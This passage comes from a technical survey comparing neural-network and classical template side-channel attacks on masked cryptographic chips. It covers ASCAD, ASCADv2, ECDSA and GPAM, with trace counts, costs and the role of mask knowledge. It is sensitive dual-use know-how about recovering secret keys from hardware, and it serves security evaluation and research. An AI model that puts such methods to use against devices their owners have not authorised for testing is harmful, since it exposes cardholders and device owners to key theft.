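They also rejected Zaid and colleagues' explanation for the gains, which was that long filters blur the relevant information and that filter length should follow from the size of the shift. In the reruns, longer filters did as well or better, and so did networks with more convolutional layers. The design that Zaid and colleagues used for AES_RD also didn't follow their own rule, which called for filters ten times as long.

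The network thus achieves the 191-trace result when training goes well. An attacker can use traces held back from the profiling set to detect failed training, and then train again. Failed training is a bigger problem for a security evaluator, who might take a network that failed to learn as evidence that a chip is safe.

### Feeding learned features to templates

Template attacks and neural networks can also be combined. Each reduces a long trace to a few informative numbers, then turns those numbers into probabilities. *The Best of Two Worlds* (Wu, Perin and Picek, 2022) uses a network for the first step and a template attack for the second.

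They trained the network on groups of three traces, two with the same label and one with a different label. Training adjusts the network to place the matching pair close together and the third trace far away. They also changed the usual measure of distance to account for how far apart the labels are. The trained network converts each trace into a short list of numbers, which an ordinary template attack then uses as input.

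After about 20 seconds of training on a graphics card, the hybrid method matched or beat the leading networks in every setting tested. The tests covered AES_HD and both versions of ASCAD, with at most 50,000 profiling traces. The ASCAD tests used a window of 4,000 samples instead of the usual 700 or 1,400, to come closer to realistic conditions.

If a template attack catches up once it is given better inputs, then its main handicap on these targets was how people had selected and compressed the samples, not its assumption of bell-curve noise. The hybrid still counts as uplift from machine learning, since a network does the compressing, but a weak template result is often due to poor sample selection and compression.

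### How the choice of samples changes the count

The choice of samples can matter more than the choice of network. Picek lists the fewest attack traces that a large search over network settings achieved on the two ASCAD versions, for different ways of selecting samples. The figures below are for networks that predict the full value of the byte.

On the standard 700 samples of the fixed-key version, the best convolutional network needed 87 traces and the best perceptron 104, about half the 191 needed in 2019. With the 100 most informative samples, picked from the whole recording using the masks, the best perceptron needed one trace. On the random-key version, the best attack using the standard window of 1,400 samples needed 78 traces, while 20 well-chosen samples were enough for a single-trace attack.

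The standard window omits two later steps of the round in which the chip handles the same masked value again after the table lookup. The full recording includes them. By the inequality given earlier, an attack that needs 87 traces may extract as little as 0.09 bit from each, while a reliable single-trace attack must extract nearly all 8 bits of the byte. Better samples therefore provided far more information than any redesign of the network on the standard window.

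With the 100 selected samples, the choice of network also hardly mattered, as 97% of the perceptrons in the search recovered the key byte. On the standard window, 69% of the perceptrons and 35% of the convolutional networks recovered it.

Deep learning does not reduce the number of attack traces for an attacker who knows the masks, because the classical attack by Bronchain, Cassiers and Standaert also needs only one. The case for deep learning is stronger when the attacker does not know the masks, because some networks have also needed only one trace in that setting, using thousands of samples that nobody had selected.

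### ASCAD's harder second version

In 2019 ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, released a better protected AES, known as ASCADv2, with 800,000 power traces of the whole encryption. It runs on a newer type of processor and has two defences. The first is a stronger form of masking, in which a byte $x$ appears only as

$$C = (x \otimes \alpha) \oplus \beta$$

Here $\otimes$ is multiplication in the finite arithmetic that AES uses, and the chip draws new random values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every encryption. The second defence is shuffling, in which the chip handles the 16 bytes in a random order so that an attacker doesn't know which byte leaks at which moment.

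A network that attacks the first ASCAD has to learn one exclusive-or between two shares. On ASCADv2 it would also have to learn a multiplication, from traces labelled only with the unmasked value. *Not so Difficult in the End* reviews the attempts and describes this relation as too complex for networks to learn. In nearly all the attacks it covers, the attacker knew the random masks, at least while profiling. The exception, by Cristiani and colleagues, used no profiling but took 100 million traces, 125 times as many as ANSSI released.

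Wu, Perin and Picek then bypassed the masking without a neural network. They noticed in the source code that the chip uses the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for all 16 bytes of an encryption, so two masked bytes are equal exactly when the unmasked bytes are equal. By comparing parts of the same trace, they recovered the relations between all the key bytes in under a minute on an ordinary processor, which leaves only 256 possible keys. But they had switched off the shuffling, and they estimate that they would need about 120 times as many traces with it on.

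Nobody can yet give a ratio like those in the table for ASCADv2, because the network and classical attacks assumed different knowledge and faced different defences. The fastest attack on its masking used a design weakness that a person had spotted, and a network trained only on labelled traces had no access to that information.

### Where the results stand

Single-trace recovery now works on targets other than ASCAD. The survey *SoK: Deep Learning-based Physical Side-channel Analysis* (Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek, 2025, last revised June 2026) reports that the best current methods break several targets with one attack trace and little manual preparation of the data. Rezaeezade finds that deep learning often outperforms traditional methods, particularly on protected devices.

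The number of attack traces cannot fall below the one already reached, so further progress on the same benchmarks can only show up in other measures, such as fewer profiling traces or less tuning. In 2020, Wouters and colleagues already thought that the reduced ASCAD set had "become easy to attack", and they urged researchers to move to longer traces and to design networks that work on several datasets instead of one network per dataset. Picek lists saturation and a lack of good datasets among the field's open problems.

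Machine learning has more room to help on newer and noisier targets. Correlation attacks test key candidates against an assumed leakage rule and fail if the rule is wrong. In *Neural Leakage Model*, Yap, Bhasin and Zhang (2025) trained a network to learn the rule from profiling traces, then converted the network into an explicit formula that an evaluator can read. This led to the first known successful correlation attack on CHES2025, a very noisy dataset. The claim covers only correlation attacks, not template attacks or other networks, so it doesn't show that the target was out of reach without machine learning.

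Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek examined whether published results can be reproduced and concluded that full reproduction is still difficult and takes a careful experimental setup. Wouters and colleagues found that random starting values are one reason. Another is that many papers report only the best network from a large search. On the standard ASCAD window, about two in three of the convolutional networks in Picek's table never recovered the key byte, so a laboratory that built one such network at random would probably fail, even though the published search found one that succeeded with 87 traces.

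## How strong the classical attacks are when done well

Most of the template attacks in the comparisons above were standard, so the networks' gains need checking against stronger classical attacks. The success of those stronger attacks depends mainly on whether the attacker knows the random masks while profiling.

### Simpler learning methods

Picek, Samiotis and colleagues (2018), in *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks for Side-Channel Analysis*, tested whether convolutional networks were worth the extra computation compared with simpler kinds of machine learning. The simpler methods were a multilayer perceptron, random forests, XGBoost (which adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and naive Bayes. The targets were the easy DPA contest v4 traces with known masks, a very noisy unprotected hardware AES, and the chip with random delays.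 The team gave the simpler methods the 50 samples that correlated best with the leakage, and tried the convolutional network on both those 50 and the full window of at least 3,000.

On the easy target, the convolutional network classified 96% of traces correctly from the full window, and XGBoost 92% from its 50 samples. This made no practical difference to key recovery, because nearly every method found the key byte in fewer than ten traces. On the noisy hardware, the convolutional network predicted the most common Hamming weight for every trace, which gives no information about the key, and naive Bayes clearly beat all the other methods. On the chip with random delays, naive Bayes, XGBoost and random forests had the best guessing entropy.

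Naive Bayes, which performed best on the noisiest target, is a simplified version of the classical template attack. It fits a bell curve to each sample and treats the samples as independent, which is the same as using a template whose covariance matrix is zero off the diagonal.

The study is weaker evidence about template attacks, because Picek and colleagues didn't run one. They reasoned that earlier work had already shown machine learning could beat them. They tested no target with unknown masks, and they tuned their convolutional network on the easy traces before reusing it on the other two datasets. A year later, a network that other researchers designed for the random-delay chip needed only five traces, so the 2018 ranking on that chip probably reflects a network poorly suited to it.

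Picek and colleagues also shuffled the samples of every trace into the same random order and retrained the network. Accuracy on the easy target fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, but guessing entropy hardly changed. Convolutional networks are built to exploit the order of samples, but that order mattered little on these traces.

### The five-minute attack

The strongest classical result on ASCAD is the single-trace, five-minute attack by Bronchain, Cassiers and Standaert mentioned earlier. They posted it in June 2021 with the open-source library it runs on, and described it as a significant improvement on the best ASCAD attacks at the time.

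An attack of this type uses separate templates for the two shares, the mask $r$ and the masked value $y \oplus r$. The attack trace yields one list of probabilities for the mask, $p_0$, and another for the masked value, $p_1$. The attacker combines them by adding up every way of arriving at $y$:

$$\hat p(y) = \sum_r p_0(r)\; p_1(y \oplus r)$$

With one-bit shares, the sum has two terms. Suppose an attacker estimates from the trace that the mask is 1 with probability 0.9 and the masked bit is 1 with probability 0.8. The secret is 0 if the two bits match, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The secret is less certain than either share, so a single-trace attack works only if both lists are close to certain.

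The attacker needs to know the masks only while profiling, because the formula accounts for every value the victim's masks could take. But profiling with known masks requires a device that reveals its random numbers, or a developer who supplies them. ASCAD's designers published the masks with the traces. Perin and colleagues note that evaluators often test products without access to the random values. Someone who buys a payment card normally wouldn't have access to them either.

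Perin and colleagues say the five-minute attack recovers the full key with fewer than 32 traces, whereas the note reports a single trace. The note's revision history doesn't explain the difference. The June 2021 version already reported a single trace, and Perin and colleagues submitted their paper in April 2022, two months before the note was revised. They identify the dataset as the random-key version of ASCAD, while the note's summary only names ASCAD. The two figures are compatible, since one is fewer than 32, and the simplest explanation is that Perin and colleagues gave a loose upper bound. The figures could also reflect different definitions of success, since an attacker who is willing to search through more keys needs fewer traces.

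The attack was profiled on the random-key version of the dataset, which makes its result more credible. In the fixed-key version, the profiling and attack traces share the same key, which Egger, Schamberger and colleagues (2022) call an unrealistic scenario in *A Second Look at the ASCAD Databases*. They trained the same networks with fixed and with varying keys and found that fixed-key training makes attacks look stronger than they are.

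Within about a year, networks had caught up in the number of attack traces they needed. Perin and colleagues report that the best earlier networks for whole recordings, with more than 50 layers, needed six and eight traces to recover a byte on the two versions of ASCAD. Their networks had at most eight hidden layers and recovered a byte from one trace. The attacks did not use the mask values, but the researchers tried up to 500 networks for each setting.

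Perin and colleagues also compared networks with Gaussian templates, giving both samples chosen with knowledge of the masks. They added artificial noise to the fixed-key ASCAD traces to create three levels of difficulty. Networks extracted more information than the templates when the signal was clearest. When it was faintest, a perceptron did best, but only after a classical compression step reduced the samples to ten numbers. Without that step, no network that predicted the full byte value extracted any useful information. The search covered 192 perceptrons and 128 convolutional networks and took about 11 hours on one graphics card with 1,000 samples per trace. The template attack had almost nothing to tune, so part of the networks' lead may come from having had more attempts.

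Classical attacks have also done well on newer ciphers. *A Template Attack on ASCON AEAD* (You, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on Ascon, a cipher for small devices, running on a 32-bit processor. The attack combined templates for fragments of each value with a search over likely keys, and succeeded close to 100% of the time from a single trace. The result depended heavily on how the compiler had optimised the program, and with some settings the attack needed about ten traces. A masked version took 100 traces.

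### Classical attacks without the masks

An attacker without the masks can still use correlation attacks, which need no profiling. Egger and colleagues ran them on all 16 key bytes of ASCAD. On the fixed-key dataset, the version that combines two points in each trace recovered the third byte, the usual target, with 620 traces. A template attack is quoted as needing 450 and the original ASCAD network 1,146, although the studies may have defined success differently. The correlation attack was also made easier by working on short segments around each byte's leakage.

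Correlation did much worse on the whole recordings. The best correlation attack on the third byte needed 3,960 traces on the fixed-key dataset and 17,160 on the random-key one, whereas Perin and colleagues' networks could recover the byte from a single trace. That ratio, in the thousands, overstates what networks add because it also includes the benefit of profiling. The networks learned from at least 50,000 profiling traces and the correlation attack from none. A classical profiled attack that works without masks would be a fairer baseline.

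The same experiments revealed a flaw in the benchmark. Masking should ensure that no single moment of a trace depends on the secret. But on the random-key recordings, a correlation attack that examines one moment at a time recovered all 14 masked bytes, using between 2,260 and 22,220 traces for each. The sixth byte leaked most. A large network trained on that byte needed 28 traces, and its next best result was 95, for the fourth byte. A score on ASCAD therefore depends partly on which byte the researchers attacked and on leaks that the masking should have prevented.

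### A comparison against a known limit

On a real device, nobody can compute the mutual information, which is the limit no attack can exceed. Bronchain, Durvaux and colleagues therefore simulated a masked device. They split a 4-bit secret into two or three shares and gave each share one sample, equal to its Hamming weight plus Gaussian noise. Because they knew exactly how the simulated device leaked, they could compute the limit. They then measured the perceived information each method reached with increasing numbers of profiling traces, up to ten million.

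The tests covered two shares at signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 1 and 0.1, and three shares at 10 and 1. The table lists the five methods by the number of profiling traces they needed, from fewest to most.

| Method | Knows the masks while profiling | Assumes bell-curve noise | Assumes shares leak independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A template for each share | yes | yes | yes |
| A network for each share | yes | no | yes |
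| A template for each combination of shares | yes | yes | no |
| One network for the secret | no | no | no |
| Mixture fitting | no | yes | no |

Mixture fitting iteratively estimates the overlapping bell curves that masking produces, and it does not require labels for which curve each trace came from.

Every method reached the ceiling with enough profiling traces. On the victim's device, an attacker who didn't know the masks could therefore do as well as one who did, and a network gained nothing over templates. The methods differed only in how much profiling they needed, and the differences grew with more noise and more shares. With two shares and a ratio of 1, a thousand profiling traces were enough for the templates on each share, while the other methods approached the same result as the number of traces grew towards a million.

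Bronchain and colleagues conclude that methods which assume more need less profiling, because they have fewer templates to fit. A 4-bit secret split into three shares takes 48 templates with one for each value of each share, but 4,096 with one for each combination of values, and each template needs its own data. Mixture fitting is an exception, since it assumes bell-curve noise but still needed more profiling than the network, which assumes nothing about the noise.

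The simulation suited the classical methods because the noise was Gaussian, the shares leaked independently, and each trace contained only informative samples, so nobody had to search for the leakage among thousands of other samples. It shows that templates lose nothing when their assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold on a chip.

### When the masking is flawed

Bronchain and colleagues then broke one of those assumptions by adding a sample to the two-share traces that leaked the unmasked secret directly, at up to a quarter of the normal signal's amplitude. Such flaws occur in practice when neighbouring wires influence each other or a circuit briefly passes through unintended states. The methods that assume independent shares fell well below the ceiling, and fell further as the flaw grew, while the single network stayed near the ceiling throughout.

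As a rough example, suppose noise is high and each of two shares leaks 0.01 bit per trace. Together they give at most 0.0001 bit about the secret. Information from a faint signal grows with the square of its amplitude, so a flaw that leaks the secret directly at a quarter of the normal amplitude gives about a sixteenth of 0.01 bit, or 0.0006 bit. That is at least six times as much as the shares give. An evaluator who models only the shares would miss the flaw and overestimate the number of traces the attack needs by a factor of at least six.

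The evaluator can guard against this by testing separately for direct leaks, as Bronchain and colleagues recommend. Relying on a network alone has the opposite weakness. *How to fool a black box machine learning based side-channel security evaluation* (Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Bronchain and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is easy to design devices for which an evaluator who applies machine learning without studying the implementation will wrongly think the key is hard to recover. An informed attacker with the same number of measurements would find the device insecure.

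### Why masking still works against networks

Masure and colleagues showed that masking still protects against neural networks, which some chip makers had questioned when networks began to break masked devices. A network can learn to recombine the shares, but with enough noise and independent shares, masking reduces the information that any attack can extract from each trace. The minimum number of attack traces therefore rises for networks as it does for templates.

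They identified three reasons a network can fall short of the ceiling: it may be too simple to represent the true probabilities, training may not find the best parameters, and there may be too few profiling traces. In simulations with one to four shares, a perceptron with a single hidden layer came close to the ceiling at every noise level, even with uninformative samples added, so the first two reasons mattered little in that setting.

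Masure and colleagues recorded 500,000 traces from a real chip running a program that handled random bytes, then treated one, two or three of the bytes as shares of a secret. With one share, the network needed a few thousand profiling traces to come close to the best score its design allowed. With two, it needed about 100,000. With three, it learned nothing below 100,000, and there was still a gap to the best score at 400,000. When a secret is split into more shares, an attacker therefore needs more profiling traces as well as more traces from the victim's device.

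The ceiling also means that an evaluator can't conclude from a network's low score that a device is safe. On the standard ASCAD window, Masure and colleagues' network extracted 0.065 bit per trace, so by the inequality given earlier it would need at least 104 attack traces for a 90% success rate. Their measured counts differed from such estimates by about 16% on average. But later attacks recovered the same byte from one trace by using other samples from the recording.

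### Building the masking scheme into the network

A network trained without the masks has to learn how the shares combine as well as where they leak. An attacker usually already knows how they combine, because only a few masking schemes are in use and the source code is often public. *Don't Learn What You Already Know* (Masure, Cristiani and colleagues, 2022) builds this knowledge into the network.

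Their design has a separate branch for each share, and each branch outputs a list of probabilities. A final layer combines the lists with the same sum the classical attack uses. This layer has no adjustable parameters, so the network only has to learn how each share leaks. The attacker still doesn't need to know the masks, because training compares only the combined output with the known secret and adjusts all the branches together.

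Building the masking scheme into the network sometimes cut the number of profiling traces needed by a factor of ten, compared with a network that has to learn the scheme. On some first-order masked ASCAD targets, very simple networks with the built-in layer succeeded while similar networks without it failed. Masure and colleagues suggest that much of researchers' effort in searching for network designs went into finding one that could learn the masking scheme. If so, part of the reported difficulty of tuning networks came from not giving them the scheme, which the attacker already knew.

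The method also works in simulation, without the random shares, against the combined multiplication and exclusive-or that protects ASCADv2. In *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, Bronchain and Standaert (2020) used an open-source AES with that kind of protection to argue that evaluations without access to the source code have serious limits. Masure and colleagues treat their simulation as an answer to the challenge that paper left open.

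For this method, the attacker has to separate the regions of the trace where each share leaks. The usual statistics can't find these regions without the masks, so the attacker must study the source code and match its instructions to patterns in the trace. Masure and Strullu did this for the ASCADv2 implementation and reduced a million samples to 15,000. This takes expert time that an ordinary network is supposed to save. Masure and colleagues also warn that the approach may not scale to many shares, and that the same problem may affect every network trained without the masks.

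Evaluators have long disagreed about how much to assume the attacker knows, and Masure and colleagues choose an attacker between the two usual positions. Academic researchers usually give the attacker the masks, which makes the analysis easier but may understate a product's security. Industry evaluators usually withhold them, which is closer to a real attack. Masure and colleagues point out that developers may also have a bad reason to withhold the masks, since a weaker test is easier to pass.

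### What attack networks learn

Researchers can look inside a trained network to see whether it works like the classical attack. Karayalcin, Krček and Picek (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Analysis*, applied mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's calculations. They focused on points in training where performance jumped suddenly, examined what the network had learned to represent, and recovered the secret masks from those representations. The method worked on realistic targets, even where few samples carried information and the network's accuracy was low.

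One reading of this result is that networks rediscover known statistics. An informed template attack models the masks from the start, and a network that represents them appears to recover the key in the same way. This reading fits the simulations, where networks and templates reached the same ceiling, and the gain from supplying the recombination step ready-made. If it is right, deep learning has automated a known attack, and a designer who has protected a chip against the best template attack has little new to fear from networks.

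The other reading is that networks remove the need for mask labels, which most real attackers can't get. The informed template attack relies on those labels, and a network can reach the same result without them. Classical methods can also work without the masks in principle, but they become unwieldy. For a byte split into two shares, mixture fitting has to estimate 256 curves for each of 256 values, or 65,536 in all. With three shares, the total is almost 17 million. Bronchain and colleagues included mixture fitting only in their two-share comparison, where it already needed more profiling than the network.

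The two readings are compatible, because one concerns the calculation and the other concerns what the attacker must know to set it up. Which matters more depends on the attacker. For an evaluator whose client provides the masks, the classical attack is at least as good on ASCAD and far quicker to run. For someone with a purchased device and no inside help, the network has a real advantage because it doesn't need the masks, though it needs more profiling traces. That advantage is hard to quantify, because the strongest classical results on ASCAD all come from attackers who had the masks.

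## What deep learning saves in expertise and what it costs in computing

Without the masks, an attacker has to do more work by hand, such as finding where in a long recording the shares leak. Neural networks now do much of that work, but the attacker has to train many of them, because many combinations of settings fail and nobody can tell beforehand which will work. Published searches have taken between tens and several hundred hours on a graphics card, which is cheap. The saving in skilled labour is harder to measure, because researchers usually report how long their computers ran but not how long a specialist would have taken.

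### The specialist's work

A specialist mounting a classical attack has to:

- align the traces;
- find the points of interest;
- choose a leakage model, the rule that links the value a chip handles to the power it draws, such as the Hamming weight;
- turn the results into a complete key, which takes further tools if the attack recovers only part of it.

Finding the points of interest is the hardest of these for an attacker without the masks. Against masking, the attacker has to test samples together rather than one at a time. Lu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Pay Attention to Raw Traces* that in the worst case this means testing every combination. A trace of 100,000 samples contains about 5 billion pairs to test against two shares, or about 167 trillion triples against three.

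Rezaeezade calls the use of deep learning in this field "far from automated". Analysts still read the source code or circuit design, pick out the relevant part of the signal and clean it up before training starts. In many studies, the network receives only a short window of the signal that the researchers had already located by other means, so those studies can't show whether a network saves the specialist that search.

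### Attacks on whole recordings

In 2021 Lu and colleagues trained networks on whole recordings of masked AES, with at least 100,000 samples in each trace for most targets. They report that the networks recovered a key byte with 8 traces on the fixed-key version of ASCAD and 10 on the random-key version. The six and eight traces mentioned earlier are the figures that Perin and colleagues quote for the same work. Lu and colleagues found that the fixed-key network concentrated on a stretch of about 4,400 samples that contains the standard 700-sample window.

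The networks still needed much expert attention. Lu and colleagues built a different one for each dataset and chose between two designs by trial and error, because one never worked on ASCAD. Two published networks that did well on short windows failed on whole recordings. In another dataset, every recording used the same key, so a network could have scored well just by recognising the message. The researchers noticed this and removed the part of the recording where the chip handles the message. An attacker who missed it could have ended up with a network that is useless against any other key.

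Perin and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge helps. They attacked four masked AES datasets under three assumptions. In the first, the attacker knows the masks while profiling and picks the samples that leak most. In the second, the attacker uses the masks only to cut out short windows around the leaks. In the third, the attacker doesn't know the masks and uses the whole first round of the cipher. In the second and third cases, they trained up to 500 randomly chosen networks per setting.

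The table gives the fewest attack traces that recovered one key byte. The last three columns describe the search on the whole round, for the type of network that gave the best result there. A network counts as successful if it recovered the byte with the attack traces available, which were 3,000 for one ASCAD version and 5,000 for the other.

| Dataset | Masks known, best samples | Masks known, short windows | Masks unknown, whole round | Networks that succeeded | Networks to try for a 95% chance | Time to try 500 networks |
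|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAD, fixed key | 1 | 87 | 1 | 39% | 7 | 33 hours on one card |
| ASCAD, random keys | 1 | 78 | 1 | 7% | 42 | 60 hours on four cards |
| CHES CTF 2018 | masks not published | 27 | 8 | 70% | 3 | 69 hours |
| DPA contest v4.2 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 5.5% | 54 | 42 hours |

The attacker needed fewer than ten traces for each of the four datasets under at least one assumption, and needed only one trace for three of them. Not knowing the masks did not increase the number of traces needed on ASCAD, but it raised the number from one to 400 on the DPA contest traces, probably because the whole round contains so much irrelevant signal.

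The sixth column follows from the fifth. If a share $p$ of networks succeeds, then $n$ networks all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the attacker needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)}$$

networks for a 95% chance of at least one success. A working attack is therefore much cheaper than the best one. On fixed-key ASCAD, 500 networks took 33 hours, or about four minutes each, so seven networks take about half an hour. The single-trace result came from the full search.

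Perin and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues' network for the same dataset took about 24 hours to train once, and that Lu's team did not say how long tuning took. Searching over 500 small networks therefore took about as long as training the large one once, and gave a slightly better result. On DPA contest v4.2 the large network did better, needing 30 traces for most keys and 120 for the hardest, while the small one needed 400.

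Network settings that worked for one key byte often failed for others. Perin and colleagues took their best convolutional network for fixed-key ASCAD, which had recovered the third byte from one trace, and retrained it for each of the 16 bytes. It failed on ten of them, even with 3,000 traces. The best perceptron recovered all 16 with at most 20 traces each, and with at most three on the random-key version. An attacker who wants the whole key may therefore have to repeat part of the search for settings.

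Networks also worked on misaligned traces without anyone realigning them. Perin and colleagues shifted the whole fixed-key traces by up to 50 samples in either direction. The share of convolutional networks that succeeded stayed at about 2.5%, though the best needed 36 traces instead of one. On the random-key version, the share fell from 4.4% to 1%. The best results came from networks that also trained on shifted copies of the traces, which the researchers had to know to include.

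Perin and colleagues mention a simpler, earlier attack on one of these datasets, the CHES CTF traces. Gohr, Jacob and Schindler found that the chip derives its round keys from the main key without any masking, and they used that flaw to recover the key from a single trace. Perin and colleagues' networks had to attack the masked part of the cipher and needed up to 288 traces for some bytes.

### Choosing a leakage model

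A network doesn't need an assumed leakage rule, but someone still has to choose what it predicts, usually either a byte's value, which has 256 possibilities, or its Hamming weight, which has nine. The choice can decide whether an attack works. On the CHES CTF traces, about 8% of Perin and colleagues' convolutional networks succeeded on the whole round when they predicted Hamming weights, and none did when they predicted the full value.

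Rezaeezade's dissertation includes a method that avoids choosing what to predict by training one network to predict every bit of the byte separately. It did better than predicting the full value, the Hamming weight or a single bit on four masked AES datasets, with the same network design and settings. For some bytes it was the only approach that recovered the key.

It is not settled whether attacks work better with the full value or its Hamming weight. In *Taking AI-Based Side-Channel Attacks to a New Dimension*, Meier, Valencia and colleagues (2026) found that Hamming weights can match the full value, and sometimes beat it, when the network is modern and the traces are suitably prepared. They also released their attacks as an easy-to-use software package. Such packages spare newcomers the programming, but newcomers still have to choose a leakage model and prepare the traces.

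### Attacks without a copy of the device or its messages

Getting a copy of the device is often harder than analysing its traces, and without one the attacker has no labelled traces to learn from. The attacker can instead label the victim's own traces according to each guess at the key and train a network on each set of labels. The labels fit the traces best when the guess is right.

In *End-to-End Non-Profiled Side-Channel Analysis on Long Raw Traces*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked raw ASCAD traces of 250,000 samples each and recovered the key with 6,000 traces in 13 minutes. The best earlier network of this kind needed 28,000 traces and 24 minutes, even though it received only a window of 1,400 samples. If the two attacks are comparable, the new network needed about two thirds fewer traces than Egger and colleagues' correlation attack on whole traces, which needed 17,160. Yu and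 colleagues also recovered the full 128-bit key from a commercial SIM card.

An attacker without a copy of the victim's device must measure the device itself many more times. The profiled networks needed one trace for the same ASCAD byte, while this attacker needs thousands. At one second per run, 6,000 traces take an hour and 40 minutes, which is no obstacle for someone who has stolen a card but may be for someone who can only borrow it.

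On an unprotected target, a neural network may save the attacker little more than choosing a leakage model. Ledger Donjon's *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* describes a network that broke a reference implementation of ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard meant to resist quantum computers, without a copy of the device or an assumed leakage model. But the same laboratory had already broken the implementation with a textbook correlation attack that needed only about 40 traces.

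Most attacks also require the message or its encrypted form, but some real attackers can see neither. In one step of the standard payment-card protocol, for example, the attacker knows only a small part of the input. An attack that uses neither the message nor its encrypted form is called a blind attack. It works because the Hamming weights of a message byte and of the S-box output form pairs, and how often each pair occurs depends on the key. If the attacker can estimate both weights from the traces, the key whose expected frequencies best fit the estimates is probably the right one.

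These estimates are usually poor, so Rezaeezade, Yap and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Blindfold*, treated them as unreliable labels for training a network. They tested it on real measurements of AES, Ascon and Kyber, the scheme from which ML-KEM derives. Earlier blind methods failed to recover the key from the same data.

The hardest AES test used traces with random shifts of up to 10 samples. Rezaeezade's dissertation reports that the true key byte had average ranks of 67 and 208 out of 256 with two earlier methods, and between 1.4 and 3.5 with networks using the new labels. In one comparison, only 1.2% of the new labels were correct, against about 3% for the earlier methods, but the errors were spread more evenly. The new labels included some correct examples of rare Hamming weights, which the earlier methods almost always mislabeled.

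The attack is not fully blind, because the researchers used the messages to find the points of interest. The results also depended heavily on the number of points. The ten best convolutional networks ranked the true byte third on average with 50 points for each value, but 40th with 20 points and 62nd with 100. A real attacker would have to find the points and choose their number without knowing the message. Rezaeezade and colleagues do not solve that problem, and their method does not work on masked devices.

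In *Cross-Algorithm Deep Learning-based Non-Profiled Side-Channel Attacks Exploiting Symmetric Leakage*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) dealt with hidden messages directly. They attacked XTS-AES, an encryption mode common in disk storage that uses a secret value to hide both the message and its encrypted form from the attacker.

### A general-purpose attack model

Side-channel specialists built all the networks above. *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2023) describes GPAM, a Google model intended for engineers without that training who want to test their own chips. GPAM uses the transformer, the network design behind large language models, and takes whole recordings of up to about 17 million samples. Only eight settings change for each new target, and an automatic search chooses them.

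For ASCADv2, the better protected AES dataset, that search took 29 days of computing on one graphics card, or 3.6 days on eight. It tried about 100 combinations of settings, at seven hours each. Bursztein and colleagues estimate that renting the machines would cost less than $2,500. Elsewhere in the paper they say that adapting GPAM takes a few hours of computing, which is accurate for one combination but not for the whole search.

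They argue that this is cheaper than paying specialists, but don't estimate how many hours a specialist would need. At $100 an hour, $2,500 pays for 25 hours of a specialist's time, or about three working days. GPAM therefore saves money only on targets that would take a specialist longer. At the same price per card, Perin and colleagues' 33-hour search would cost about $120.

The $2,500 excludes the work of recording traces, which took from several weeks to months for each of the team's own datasets. These datasets were as large as 3.7 terabytes. It also excludes the large one-off search the team ran to design GPAM. The experiments in the paper took more than a year of computing in total. Other users don't have to repeat the design work, but they do have to record traces from their own chip.

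GPAM's main test was ECDSA, a common type of digital signature. For each signature, the device combines its private key with a fresh secret number. Anyone who learns that number for one signature, or a few bits of it for enough signatures, can compute the private key. The team tested four versions of the calculation, three of which hide the secret number with random masks. The table shows how often GPAM identified the number's first byte from one recording of a second chip. Blind guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time.

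| Protection of the secret number | Masks known in training | Masks unknown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Mask subtracted from it | 79% | 0.3% |
| Divided by a mask | 66% | 23% |
| Both | 9% | not reported |

Without the masks, GPAM did no better than guessing on one protected version, and on the other it did much worse than with them. The team also specified in the network how the masks combine with the secret. Chip designers have the masks and know how they combine, so they can use GPAM as intended. An outsider with a purchased device gets much less out of it.

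Turning the predictions into a private key took further skill. The attack needed the first four bits of the secret number for each of 80 signatures, with almost no mistakes. On the version with subtracted masks, GPAM got these bits right 95% of the time, so its predictions for 80 random signatures would all be right in only about one attempt in 70. On the version with both protections, it was right 72% of the time, which lowers the chance to about three in a trillion.

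Bursztein and colleagues recovered the private key from all three protected versions, including the divided version when they trained without the masks. They did this by favouring signatures on which GPAM's predictions were more reliable. They found their rules for doing so partly by trial and error, and they warn that these rules may not carry over to other targets. They say that general models complement specialists' attacks and don't replace them.

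Later work has reduced the need for this last step. Gohr, Laus and Leander (*Robust Single-Trace Full-Key Extraction from Million-Point Traces With Cross-Implementation Transfer*, 2026) used the same recordings. They note that earlier attacks on such long traces needed a lot of computation and recovered only parts of the key shares. Their network recovers complete 256-bit shares from a single recording, which Bursztein and colleagues had thought GPAM could not do.

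### The cost of unreliable training

Failed training matters more to an evaluator than to an attacker, and even a large search can fail to find a working network. Among Perin and colleagues' perceptrons on DPA contest v4.2, only 0.14% succeeded on the whole round when they predicted the full value of the byte. At that rate, about half of all searches over 500 networks would find no successful network. An evaluator who ran one of those unsuccessful searches might pass a chip that another network can break with 400 traces.

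Rezaeezade tested several ways to get more out of a limited search. More profiling traces improved most networks but not all, and the gain was hard to predict. An evaluator can therefore save time by searching on a small set of traces and then training the chosen network on a larger one, though this doesn't always work. Methods that restrict a network to prevent overfitting also helped on average, but they generally lengthened training, and the benefit depended on the network's other settings.

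Combining several mediocre networks brought more improvement for the computing used. On Ascon, the combination easily beat the best single network from the search, and it needed little extra computing because the search had already trained its members. Rezaeezade writes that it broke protected Ascon when other techniques had not. Template attacks had already recovered keys from a masked version in 2023 (You, Kuhn and colleagues), so the claim can be true only of the particular implementation tested. These methods all still require a search for settings, which Rezaeezade considers the main step in any evaluation with deep learning.

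Rezaeezade suggests that researchers could eventually train one large model on traces from many devices and ciphers, then adapt it to each new target with little tuning, as developers do with language models. Evaluators would have much less searching to do, but the model would also make attacks easier for less skilled people. Early attempts to reuse networks across targets have not yet produced one that works reliably on many of them.

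## Whether laboratory results carry over to real devices

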